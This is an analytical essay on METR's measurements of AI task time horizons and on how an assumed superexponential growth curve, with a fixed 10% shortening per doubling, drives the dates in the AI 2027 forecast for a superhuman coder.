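# How assumed superexponential growth in AI time horizons shaped the AI 2027 timelines forecast

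## March 2025: how METR measured the length of tasks AI can do

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI takes over the programming work of a leading AI company in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) sets out the forecast behind it. One of its two models extends a measured trend in AI ability until the AI is good enough to do that work. The resulting date alone doesn't show whether it comes from the data or from the curve chosen to extend the data.

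The data came from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa, West and colleagues proposed measuring all AI models on one scale, the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate. An AI with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people an hour, though the AI itself usually needs much less time. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year was retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which is more exact because nearly all the tasks involve software.

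A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may do much better on some of them than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a time horizon of a little over 2 hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks in the range of roughly 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

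### The tasks and the people who timed them

Kwa and colleagues used about 170 tasks from three collections. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest take a person about a minute (looking up a fact on Wikipedia), a mid-length one takes 56 minutes (writing a script to convert data between formats, working only from examples), and the longest take around 30 hours. RE-Bench added seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, which METR rated at eight hours each. METR also wrote 66 new tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), that take between 1 and 30 seconds. One is to pick which of four files most likely contains a password.

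The six-year trend depends on these short tasks. GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's models of 2019 and 2020, failed everything that takes a person more than a minute, so the other two collections can't be used to compare them. Kwa and colleagues had first tried without the short tasks, on models from 2023 onward, and found that time horizons doubled about every six months. With 2024 models alone, the doubling time was about three months. They judged this result too unstable to extrapolate from, so they looked for older data.

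METR measured the length of each task by having people do it. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience worked in the same computer environment as the AI and earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks. In total, there were more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. METR had no usable timings for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

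These lengths have errors in both directions. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the long ones, which people often failed more than half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for the failures and found that the AI horizons rose by 28–47%. But the contractors were also unfamiliar with the material, which makes tasks look longer. When METR gave a few real issues from one of its own code repositories to contractors and to the repository's maintainers, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. An hour on METR's scale is therefore an hour for a competent newcomer, and possibly a few minutes for someone who knows the project.

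The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear scoring or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, but they improved at about the same pace on messy and tidy tasks.

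### From success rates to a horizon

Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For every model, success gets rarer as tasks get longer. METR's shorter post of the same title (2025) gives the picture for early 2025: nearly 100% success on tasks under 4 minutes, and under 10% on tasks over about 4 hours. To turn this into one number, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results:

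$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time for the task. The fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the results. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other number, *β*, sets how steeply success falls off with length. The formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

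With *β* = 1, halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success.

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon, *h*, divided by 4<sup>1/*β*</sup>. That makes it half the 50% horizon if *β* is 2, a quarter if *β* is 1, and a fifth if *β* is about 0.86. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon across their models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model and the best they measured, it was nearer a quarter, at about 15 minutes compared with 59. Lifland and Jurkovic started their extrapolation from those 15 minutes.

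The 80% horizon of 15 minutes comes from the same two-parameter logistic curve as the 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so a bad fit anywhere along the curve can move both. AI models sometimes fail very easy tasks. The curve allows almost no failures there, so the fit flattens to accommodate them, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested this on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR also reported in that note that it had mistakenly included an extra penalty term in the fit, which had slightly flattened all the curves and lowered the 80% horizons. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought".

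*How to game the METR plot* makes a blunter complaint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at around 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours and at none of those that take two to four. The curve can't drop that sharply, so it crosses 50% at 59 minutes. Only 14 tasks were in the range from one to four hours.

An error in the measured time horizon has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true 80% horizon was 30 minutes rather than 15, the model was one doubling further along, and the forecast date moves earlier by one doubling time, which is a matter of months. An error in the doubling time shifts the date much more, because it is repeated in every later doubling.

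### The trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 11 leading models against their release dates, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. (Their introduction says 13 models; their summary and appendix say 11.) On a logarithmic scale, the points fall close to a straight line. Its slope means that the horizon doubles every 212 days, or about 7 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons double every 213 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affects the pace.

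METR calculated the error bars with a bootstrap, repeating the analysis 10,000 times, each time on a random resample of its task families, tasks and runs. Any one model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. The slope of the trend is more certain, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises all the models' horizons together and leaves the line about as steep. In ErnestScribbler's check, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

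The recent part of the trend is much less certain. From 2024 onward the doubling time was about 3.5 months, but only six models fall in that period, and Lifland and Jurkovic, who used the figure, noted "few data points" beside it. Two of the models alone give nearly the same doubling time. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 9 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes some nine months later, an increase of 2.7 doublings.

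Kwa and colleagues thought the faster pace might come from a new style of training, in which developers reward models for completing long sequences of actions. It might last, or it might be a one-time gain from easy improvements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using a later, larger set of METR's results, they found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models' time horizons were moving through that range for much of 2024, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

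These numbers describe AI in early 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), leading models can finish tasks that take people about a work week.

### METR's own projection

Kwa and colleagues also extended their trend line to a 50% horizon of one month of work, which they took as 167 hours. They reasoned that new employees start to be worth their pay about a month into a job. Their example starts from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching 166 hours takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the 218-day doubling time they used for the example. The date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon was half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time was twice as long.

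Their full analysis put the one-month horizon in late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. That leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. Using only the 2024–25 trend, METR projected an earlier date, around 2027 or early 2028. These ranges account only for noise in the past measurements. Kwa and colleagues said that most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether it holds for real work.

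METR also considered other curves. A straight line fitted the horizons poorly, and so did a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. A double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows, can match an ordinary exponential almost exactly, so it can never fit worse. But the ordinary exponential, with two parameters, already accounted for at least 96% of the variation, and with only 11 models, METR expected any extra parameter to fit noise. It had a similar objection to curves that eventually level off, because their early part looks just like an exponential and there was nothing in the data to show where a plateau might be. These are sound reasons for fitting an exponential to 11 points, but they don't settle how the horizon will grow in the future, and METR's paper notes that an AI able to do every task a human expert can would have an infinite horizon.

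### Three kinds of growth, and a simulation

Growth is exponential when every doubling takes the same time. It is superexponential when successive doublings take less and less time, and subexponential when they take more and more. Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 10 months:

| Growth | Months per doubling | Total for 3 doublings | Total for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
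| Exponential | 10, 10, 10, 10, … | 30 | 100 |
| Superexponential | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3, … | 27 | 65 |
| Subexponential | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3, … | 33 | 159 |

Lifland and Jurkovic used these same steps of 10% for their two bent curves. Over three doublings, the bend changes the total time by three months, which would be hard to detect in data as noisy as METR's. After ten doublings, the horizon has grown from 15 minutes to 256 hours, and the superexponential curve is almost three years ahead of the exponential one, while the subexponential curve is almost five years behind it.

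A forecaster who is unsure of the doubling time, the target and the kind of growth can combine these uncertainties in a simulation. In each run, the program draws a random value for every input from a range the forecaster finds plausible, then calculates a date. After thousands of runs, the middle date is the median, and removing the earliest and latest tenths leaves the 80% interval. Lifland and Jurkovic use lognormal distributions for most of their inputs, which are symmetrical in ratios. For example, one input with an 80% interval of 0.5 to 18 months has a median of 3 months, which is six times the lower end and a sixth of the upper.

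The random draws add no evidence of their own. A time horizon has to double 9.4 times to grow from 15 minutes to 167 hours. Starting in March 2025, that would take until around September 2030 if each doubling takes 7 months, or until around the end of 2027 if each takes 3.5 months. A program that draws doubling times between 3.5 and 7 months will produce dates between those two, clustered according to the weight the forecaster gave each trend. Likewise, if the forecaster gives superexponential growth a 40% chance, about 40% of the runs will have it.

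## April 2025: the AI 2027 forecast and its growth curve

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built a simulation of this kind to forecast when AI would reach one milestone, the superhuman coder. Lifland belonged to the AI Futures Project, the small group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Jurkovic was at Harvard University and interned part-time at METR. They also asked FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for its own forecasts.

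A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only much faster and more cheaply. By Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. The tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running, so a company with a superhuman coder may still need people to direct its research. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the forecast starts with this milestone because AI's abilities may improve very quickly once it automates AI research, and he expected coding to be the first part of that research it automates.

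### The scenario's date, the models' dates and the authors' dates

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed.

The forecast that came with the scenario has a range of dates for each forecaster. These are the medians, with 80% intervals in brackets:

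| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon-extension model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The time-horizon-extension model extends METR's trend. The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning problems, and adds the estimated time for AI to gain the skills it still lacks. The bottom row shows each forecaster's final judgement, after allowing for whatever the models leave out.

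Lifland later gave his two model medians to the month, as August 2027 and December 2028. The most likely year in his time-horizon-extension results was 2026. That is earlier than the median because runs can fall decades after it but no more than about two years before it.

Lifland's overall median of 2030 is later than both. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he explained that he had allowed for the models being flawed or missing something, and that other ways of estimating the date mostly gave later dates. FutureSearch, which used only the benchmarks-and-gaps model, made a smaller adjustment. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* (2025), Schwarz put FutureSearch's median at January 2032 within the model and November 2033 overall. The overall median was later mainly because governments might intervene, or companies might stumble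 or have other priorities.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, isn't in the table. His median in April 2025 was 2028, but that was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group uses to mean AI that beats top human experts across the board. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, a year after his median for the coder. Comparing Kokotajlo's 2028 with Lifland's 2030 for the coder therefore understates their disagreement.

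According to a reply in the discussion under *Comments on AI 2027*, the scenario is set in 2027 because each of its authors thought 2027 was roughly the most likely year and gave at least about a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by then. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it, but that 2027 was still his most likely year and the date would have been "annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the scenario as about an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

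### The scenario came before METR's graph

A reader of the scenario could easily conclude that its date comes from METR's trend. A box in *AI 2027* headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027" opens with METR's doubling times. If the trend keeps speeding up, the authors wrote there, AIs could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. Below this they drew a steep curve through METR's data. (In December 2025 they replaced the curve, having found a mistake in how they had made it.)

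Kokotajlo gave a different account when a reader asked why the curve wasn't an ordinary exponential. He said the authors had formed their views on timelines and mostly finished writing the scenario before METR published its graph, so the graph hadn't influenced their dates.

According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022, and the group started the first draft of AI 2027 in January 2024. In February 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028. He said the main reason was the benchmarks-and-gaps argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were then developing. METR's paper came out in March 2025, the month before the scenario.

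Kokotajlo's original reasons for 2027 were more intuitive. Lifland recalled on AXRP that AI in early 2024 already seemed very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and companies had barely begun to train for those. Kokotajlo thought a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark that would last beyond 2027 if its trend continued.

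Lifland's views changed more, though also mostly before METR had published anything on time horizons. His median for AGI was 2038 in January 2024, 2035 by the middle of that year and 2032 in December, when early versions of the timelines model gave shorter timelines than he had expected and RE-Bench scores were higher than he would have guessed. By April 2025 it was 2031.

Lifland also said on AXRP that the timelines forecast was done late in the project and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes. He found METR's trend the most useful thing to extrapolate once it existed. So METR's measurements can't be why the scenario is set in 2027, but they are an input to the medians of the time-horizon-extension model, along with several numbers that Lifland and Jurkovic chose themselves.

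### What went into the model

The model starts from the time horizon of the best public AI and doubles it repeatedly until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. It then makes two small corrections and shortens the whole timeline to account for AI helping with the research. In the table, square brackets show 80% intervals, and task lengths in months and years are working time, with 2,000 hours to a year.

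| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months [2.5, 9] | 4.5 months [2.5, 9] | Judgement between measured trends |
| Chance of exponential growth | 45% | 50% | Judgement |
| Chance of superexponential growth | 45% | 40% | Judgement |
| Chance of subexponential growth | 10% | 10% | Judgement |
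| Change per doubling, if not exponential | 10% | 10% | Judgement |
| Required horizon | 10 years [1 month, 1,200 years] | 1.5 months [16 hours, 2 years] | Judgement |
| Cost and speed adjustment | 4 months [0.5, 30] | 4 months [0.5, 30] | Judgement from measured prices |
| Lead of internal over public models | 1.2 months [0.25, 6] | 1.2 months [0.25, 6] | Judgement |
| Research speedup from a superhuman coder | 8.5 [2.5, 40] | 5.5 [2, 20] | Judgement |

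Only the first row is a plain measurement. Every run of the simulation starts from exactly that figure, although METR's error bars for it are wide.

To estimate the doubling time, Lifland and Jurkovic considered METR's long-term trend of 7 months, its recent trend of 3.5 months, and the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a separate coding benchmark, where the doubling time had been 2.5 months since late 2023. They thought the long-term trend was the most robust but gave weight to the faster recent ones, and settled on about 4.5 months without using a formula. The simulation draws the doubling time from a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, which has a median of 4.7. Only about a fifth of the runs use 7 months or more, so METR's long-term trend, which has the most data behind it, is towards the slow end of the simulated range.

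The probabilities for the three kinds of growth are even rougher estimates. Lifland and Jurkovic supported the superexponential case by citing the recent speedup in METR's data and the idea that very long tasks need few skills beyond those that long tasks need. But when asked about the 45% chance of superexponential growth in a 2026 AXRP interview, Lifland recalled thinking that growth should probably be superexponential. He didn't know of much empirical support, though, and many people seemed to disagree, so he gave superexponential and exponential growth similar weight.

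The two forecasters differ most on the required horizon. Lifland's median is about 80 times Jurkovic's, mainly because he allowed for METR's tasks being easier than real engineering work. Starting from 15 minutes, it takes about ten doublings to reach Jurkovic's figure and a little over sixteen to reach Lifland's.

The forecast adjusts for cost and speed because an AI can be good enough to do the work but still too slow or expensive to count as a superhuman coder. Lifland first estimated that going from human cost and speed to 30 times better on both would take 6.9 months. He relied partly on data from Epoch AI, a research group, which had found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. In METR's data, AI was already about five times faster than people on average, and perhaps five to ten times cheaper, so Lifland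 and Jurkovic reduced the adjustment to 4 months. In December 2025 they added a correction saying that Lifland should have considered speed and the number of copies instead of speed and cost. With that method, his data would have given a first estimate of 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on which trend he used.

The simulation subtracts about a month from the forecast date because companies have models internally before they release them. METR mostly tests released models, but the milestone counts from when a company has the AI internally.

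### A curve with an end date

Lifland and Jurkovic didn't write out an equation for the superexponential case, but it follows from their rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Call the first doubling time *T*, and call the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one *d*, which here is 0.9. The second doubling takes *Td*, the third *Td*<sup>2</sup>, and so on, so *n* doublings take

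$$S_n = T + Td + Td^2 + \dots + Td^{\,n-1}$$

Multiplying both sides by *d* gives nearly the same sum, moved along by one term. Subtracting it cancels everything except the first term and the last:

$$S_n - dS_n = T - Td^n \quad\Rightarrow\quad S_n = \frac{T(1-d^n)}{1-d}$$

With *T* = 4.5 months and *d* = 0.9, this is 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) months. Starting from 15 minutes, the curve goes like this:

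| Doubling | Months it takes | Months so far | Horizon reached | Months so far if growth is exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 30 minutes | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 4.1 | 8.6 | 1 hour | 9 |
| 3rd | 3.6 | 12.2 | 2 hours | 13.5 |
| 4th | 3.3 | 15.5 | 4 hours | 18 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 18.4 | 8 hours | 22.5 |
| 10th | 1.7 | 29.3 | 256 hours | 45 |
| 16th | 0.9 | 36.7 | 8 years | 72 |
| 20th | 0.6 | 39.5 | 131 years | 90 |
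| 30th | 0.2 | 43.1 | 134,000 years | 135 |

The total time stays below 45 months for any number of doublings, because 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Counting from March 2025, the curve therefore reaches every time horizon, however long, before the end of December 2028. By that date, an exponential curve with the same first doubling time has reached 256 hours, or about a month and a half of work.

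Solving for the horizon *H* after *t* months shows the same thing:

$$H = 15\text{ minutes} \times \left(1 - \frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.6}$$

As *t* approaches 45, the bracket approaches zero and the horizon goes to infinity. After 45 months the formula gives no meaningful answer. An infinite horizon can make sense, as METR's paper allows, but here *T* and *d* alone determine when it happens.

In general the limit is *T*/(1 − *d*), which is 10*T* when *d* is 0.9. It doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required horizon, so the required horizon matters much less than its range suggests. Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400. With the middle doubling time, the superexponential curve reaches the bottom of that interval after 28 months and the top after 41, while the exponential curve takes 42 months and 104 months. Under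 the superexponential curve, a forecaster can therefore be extremely unsure how capable a superhuman coder has to be and still be fairly sure of the date.

The limit depends heavily on the doubling time, *T*. It is 25 months if *T* is 2.5 months, the bottom of its interval, and 90 months if *T* is 9 months. About nine-tenths of the superexponential runs have a *T* below 9 months, so they reach any required horizon by September 2032, even without counting any research speedup. The tail of Lifland's results, which stretches to 2039, must therefore come mostly from the other two kinds of growth.

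### The 10% had no range

Lifland and Jurkovic fixed *d* at 0.9 in every superexponential run, although they gave nearly every other uncertain input an interval. They did not explain why they chose a 10% reduction per doubling over some other figure. The figure seems to have started as an example. When METR's paper came out, Kokotajlo commented publicly that he expected the trend to be superexponential, with each doubling taking, say, 10% less time, and that a quick calculation with Lifland pointed to AGI in 2028. One of METR's researchers replied that the paper had left out such a forecast because it would depend so heavily on prior beliefs, such as whether the speedup was 10% or 20% per doubling.

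The choice makes a difference of years. These are the times to Lifland's ten-year horizon, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and no research speedup:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a 10-year horizon | Date, from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 | January 2027 |
| 10% | 37 | April 2028 |
| 5% | 51 | June 2029 |
| 0% (exponential) | 73 | April 2031 |

METR's eleven data points can't do much to choose between these rows.

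In May 2025 Lifland gave *d* a range around 10%, and the model's median moved by only about a month. Such a range makes some runs faster and others slower, so the median stays roughly where it was. Adding the range doesn't test whether it should be centred on 10%, which is the larger question.

### The exponential case speeds up too

All the figures in months so far assume progress at the 2024 pace. The last input, the research speedup, converts them into calendar time.

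*AI 2027* defines a speedup of 1.5 to mean that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The figure includes everything that slows research down, such as waiting for experiments to finish. It applies only to progress on algorithms, which Lifland and Jurkovic took to be half of AI progress in 2024. The other half comes from more computing power, and they didn't assume AI would speed that up.

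In the time-horizon-extension model, the speedup starts at 1.1 in the present day, according to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a later reply to a pseudonymous critic. It rises as AI gets closer to the superhuman coder milestone, where it reaches a median of 8.5 for Lifland or 5.5 for Jurkovic. At this stage in the scenario, Agent-3 speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold. The simulation calculates the speedup between the present day and the milestone with a formula in which the forecasters later found an error.

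Under Lifland's estimate, half of progress eventually runs at 8.5 times the 2024 pace and half stays at that pace, for an average of 4.75 times. A doubling that takes 4.5 months at the 2024 pace then takes less than one. So even in the case labelled "exponential", the doubling time falls from a little over four months at the start to about one month near the end, and the curve also bends upwards when plotted against calendar time.

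In the April 2025 version of *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the forecasters asked whether doubling times would "speed up, slow, or stay the same", and gave about even odds to speeding up and staying the same. In December 2025 they added that the question was about growth before taking the automation of AI research into account. Very few of the simulation's runs kept a constant doubling time, as in METR's trend, though a reader of the original table could reasonably have thought that half did.

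The speedup is also much of the reason the median fell in 2027. With the middle value of every input and no speedup, Lifland's superexponential path takes 37 months to reach a ten-year horizon. Adding 4 months for cost and speed and subtracting 1.2 for the internal lead brings the total to about 40 months, or July 2028. His exponential path takes about 76 months, until July 2031. Jurkovic's shorter required horizon gives November 2027 for the superexponential path and March 2029 for the exponential one.

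Lifland's published median for this model was August 2027, earlier than either of his two dates. Those dates come from single runs with middle values, which needn't match the median of a whole simulation, but the random draws can't explain the difference. Only 45% of his runs are superexponential. Without the assumed speedup from future AI, roughly half of those runs and most of the others would finish after July 2028, so the median would also be later than July 2028. The speedup therefore brought Lifland's date forward by at least 11 months, in addition to any time already saved by the superexponential curve.

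## April 2025: how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs

Lifland put the horizon required for a superhuman coder at ten years of working time, and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. They count a month as four 40-hour weeks, so Jurkovic's figure is 240 hours, compared with Lifland's 20,000. Reading Jurkovic's figure as calendar time would give about 1,100 hours, which is more than two doublings too high.

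METR's longest task takes a person about 30 hours. Jurkovic's figure is eight times as long and Lifland's is almost 700 times as long, so both refer to tasks that METR would have to create.

### Lifland: six months of real work, or ten years of METR's tasks

To reach his figure, Lifland first imagined a test made of real tasks from an AI company, with each task's length measured by how long the best engineers take when they have strong incentives to be quick. He thought a superhuman coder would need a six-month horizon on that test, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. He reasoned that an AI that can fairly consistently do six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects, and that a horizon under a week was very unlikely to be enough.

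Lifland then converted this to METR's scale. METR's tasks are easier than real work, and the people who timed them were slower than top engineers, so six months on METR's scale corresponds to less than six months on the imagined test. He therefore raised the middle figure from six months to ten years, a factor of 20. The bottom of the interval went from a week to a month, and the top from 12 years to 1,200. He granted that 1,200 years sounds high, but thought the gap between METR's tasks and the real world could be very large.

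Lifland's main reason for the factor of 20 was that a program scores every METR task, whereas an engineer on a real project often can't tell for weeks whether the work is any good. His other reasons were about the contractors, who were competent but not the best in the world, weren't always experts in the field of the task, and had never seen the code before. METR also scores some tasks more harshly than a real employer would, which is a reason for a smaller factor. He gave no separate number for any of these considerations, so the factor of 20 is a single overall judgement.

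Only the effect of unfamiliar code has been measured, and the evidence is limited. Kwa and colleagues had four issues that both a contractor and a maintainer of METR's own code had worked on. Three each took the maintainer 5 minutes and the contractors 69 to 93 minutes. The fourth took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes. The finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long comes from these four issues.

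People disagree about what that finding implies for long tasks. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* applies it in full and also raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, which together delay the date of a one-month horizon by more than three years. A commenter there objected that people only have to learn a codebase once. Someone new to the code might need two months for a job that takes an insider one month, or six months in a very tricky field, but not 5 to 18 months. On that view the correction is about one doubling, which takes 7 months on METR's trend.

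I find no measurement that settles this.

The 20-minute issue did have the smallest ratio of the four, which is consistent with the reply, but it is only one short task. Lifland had already made the reply's point that people on long tasks have time to learn the code. If unfamiliarity with the code accounts for a factor of two to four on such tasks, other causes must account for the remaining factor of five to ten in his factor of 20.

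Kwa and colleagues found that contractors' times predicted AI models' results on the issues much better than the maintainers' times did. For example, the easiest issue for METR's maintainers was writing comments in ten files, which took them under five minutes. It took a contractor more than an hour and a half, and AI models failed it in all 30 attempts. But a company deciding whether to replace its engineers would compare the AI with people who know the code.

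### Jurkovic: what people score on the same tasks

Jurkovic, who also co-authored METR's paper, started from the contractors' results. Their 50% time horizon, calculated the same way as an AI's, is only about 90 minutes. AI might therefore outperform people at many coding tasks by the time its own horizon reaches 90 minutes. Jurkovic considered ten years a sensible upper bound, but thought that an AI with a one-month horizon on METR's scale could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues. The resulting interval runs from 16 hours to 4,000 hours (two years of work).

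The 90-minute figure is weak support for a low threshold. METR paid contractors for up to 8 hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues would have expected a human horizon of around 8 hours. They considered the lower result artificial. Contractors earned more by finishing tasks, which gave them a reason to guess quickly or abandon a hard task for another. Some lacked the expertise for a task, and others may have got bored. These problems don't limit what a company's engineers achieve over several months on one project. OpenAI's o3, which came out later in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, but no AI company could replace its engineers with it.

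METR's paper has a better argument for a threshold near one month. It cites Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who wrote in 2023 that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month for a task would be better than people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Ngo meant tasks of every kind, though, and Kwa and colleagues noted that their forecast covers only software and research tasks.

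The two forecasters' ranges overlap less evenly than one might expect from their widths. If both ranges follow the lognormal shape used in the simulation, Lifland gave about a 12% chance that a horizon of 240 hours or less would be enough for a superhuman coder, while Jurkovic gave only about a 2% chance that one would need a horizon of more than ten years.

### Why 80%

The required horizon must also be defined at a particular success rate, and both forecasters used 80%. Lifland started with an AI exactly as good as the company's engineers and with the same spread of skills. Such an AI would succeed on a little under 50% of tasks of a given length, partly because METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts.

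AI's skills are less even than people's. Lifland guessed that an AI that succeeds at 40% of tasks within a human's time and budget would reach only 45–50% with ten times as long, because some tasks are beyond it. He thought the required success rate for AI like that might have to be above 90%. But he expected a superhuman coder to have fewer such gaps, because it would be better at planning and correcting its own mistakes. He settled on 80%, which seemed about right to him and was convenient because METR publishes 80% horizons.

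The simulation doesn't vary this figure. Lifland and Jurkovic reasoned that a stricter success rate can always be expressed as a longer required horizon, and METR's success curve gives the exchange rate. The odds of success rise from 4 to 1 at 80% to 9 to 1 at 90%, so

$$\frac{h_{80}}{h_{90}} = \left(\frac{9}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For values of *β* between 0.86 and 1, this is a factor of about 2.3 to 2.6, or a little over one doubling. A 98% requirement would add about four doublings. In its January 2026 note, METR wrote that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging or hard to spot. But the curve is least trustworthy at such high success rates. According to the same note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, far more than METR has.

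### What the disagreement is worth in months

Converting the required horizon into a date requires a doubling time and a growth curve. Starting from 15 minutes, Jurkovic's required horizon is 9.9 doublings away and Lifland's is 16.3.

With a first doubling time of *T*, the exponential curve therefore takes 9.9*T* and 16.3*T*. The superexponential curve takes 10*T*(1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) for *n* doublings, which gives 6.5*T* and 8.2*T*. The table applies these multiples to the forecast's middle doubling time of 4.5 months and to METR's long-term 7 months. These are new calculations that Lifland and Jurkovic did not publish, and they leave out the cost adjustment, the lead of internal models and the research speedup.

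| First doubling time | Growth | Months to 240 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | Exponential | 45 (December 2028) | 73 (April 2031) | 29 |
| 4.5 months | Superexponential | 29 (August 2027) | 37 (April 2028) | 8 |
| 7 months | Exponential | 69 (December 2030) | 114 (September 2034) | 45 |
| 7 months | Superexponential | 45 (December 2028) | 57 (December 2029) | 12 |

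(The differences come from the unrounded figures.)

With the 4.5-month doubling time, the 83-fold disagreement over the required horizon shifts the forecast date by 29 months if growth is exponential and by 8 months if it is superexponential. How much the threshold matters therefore depends largely on which growth curve the forecaster assumes.

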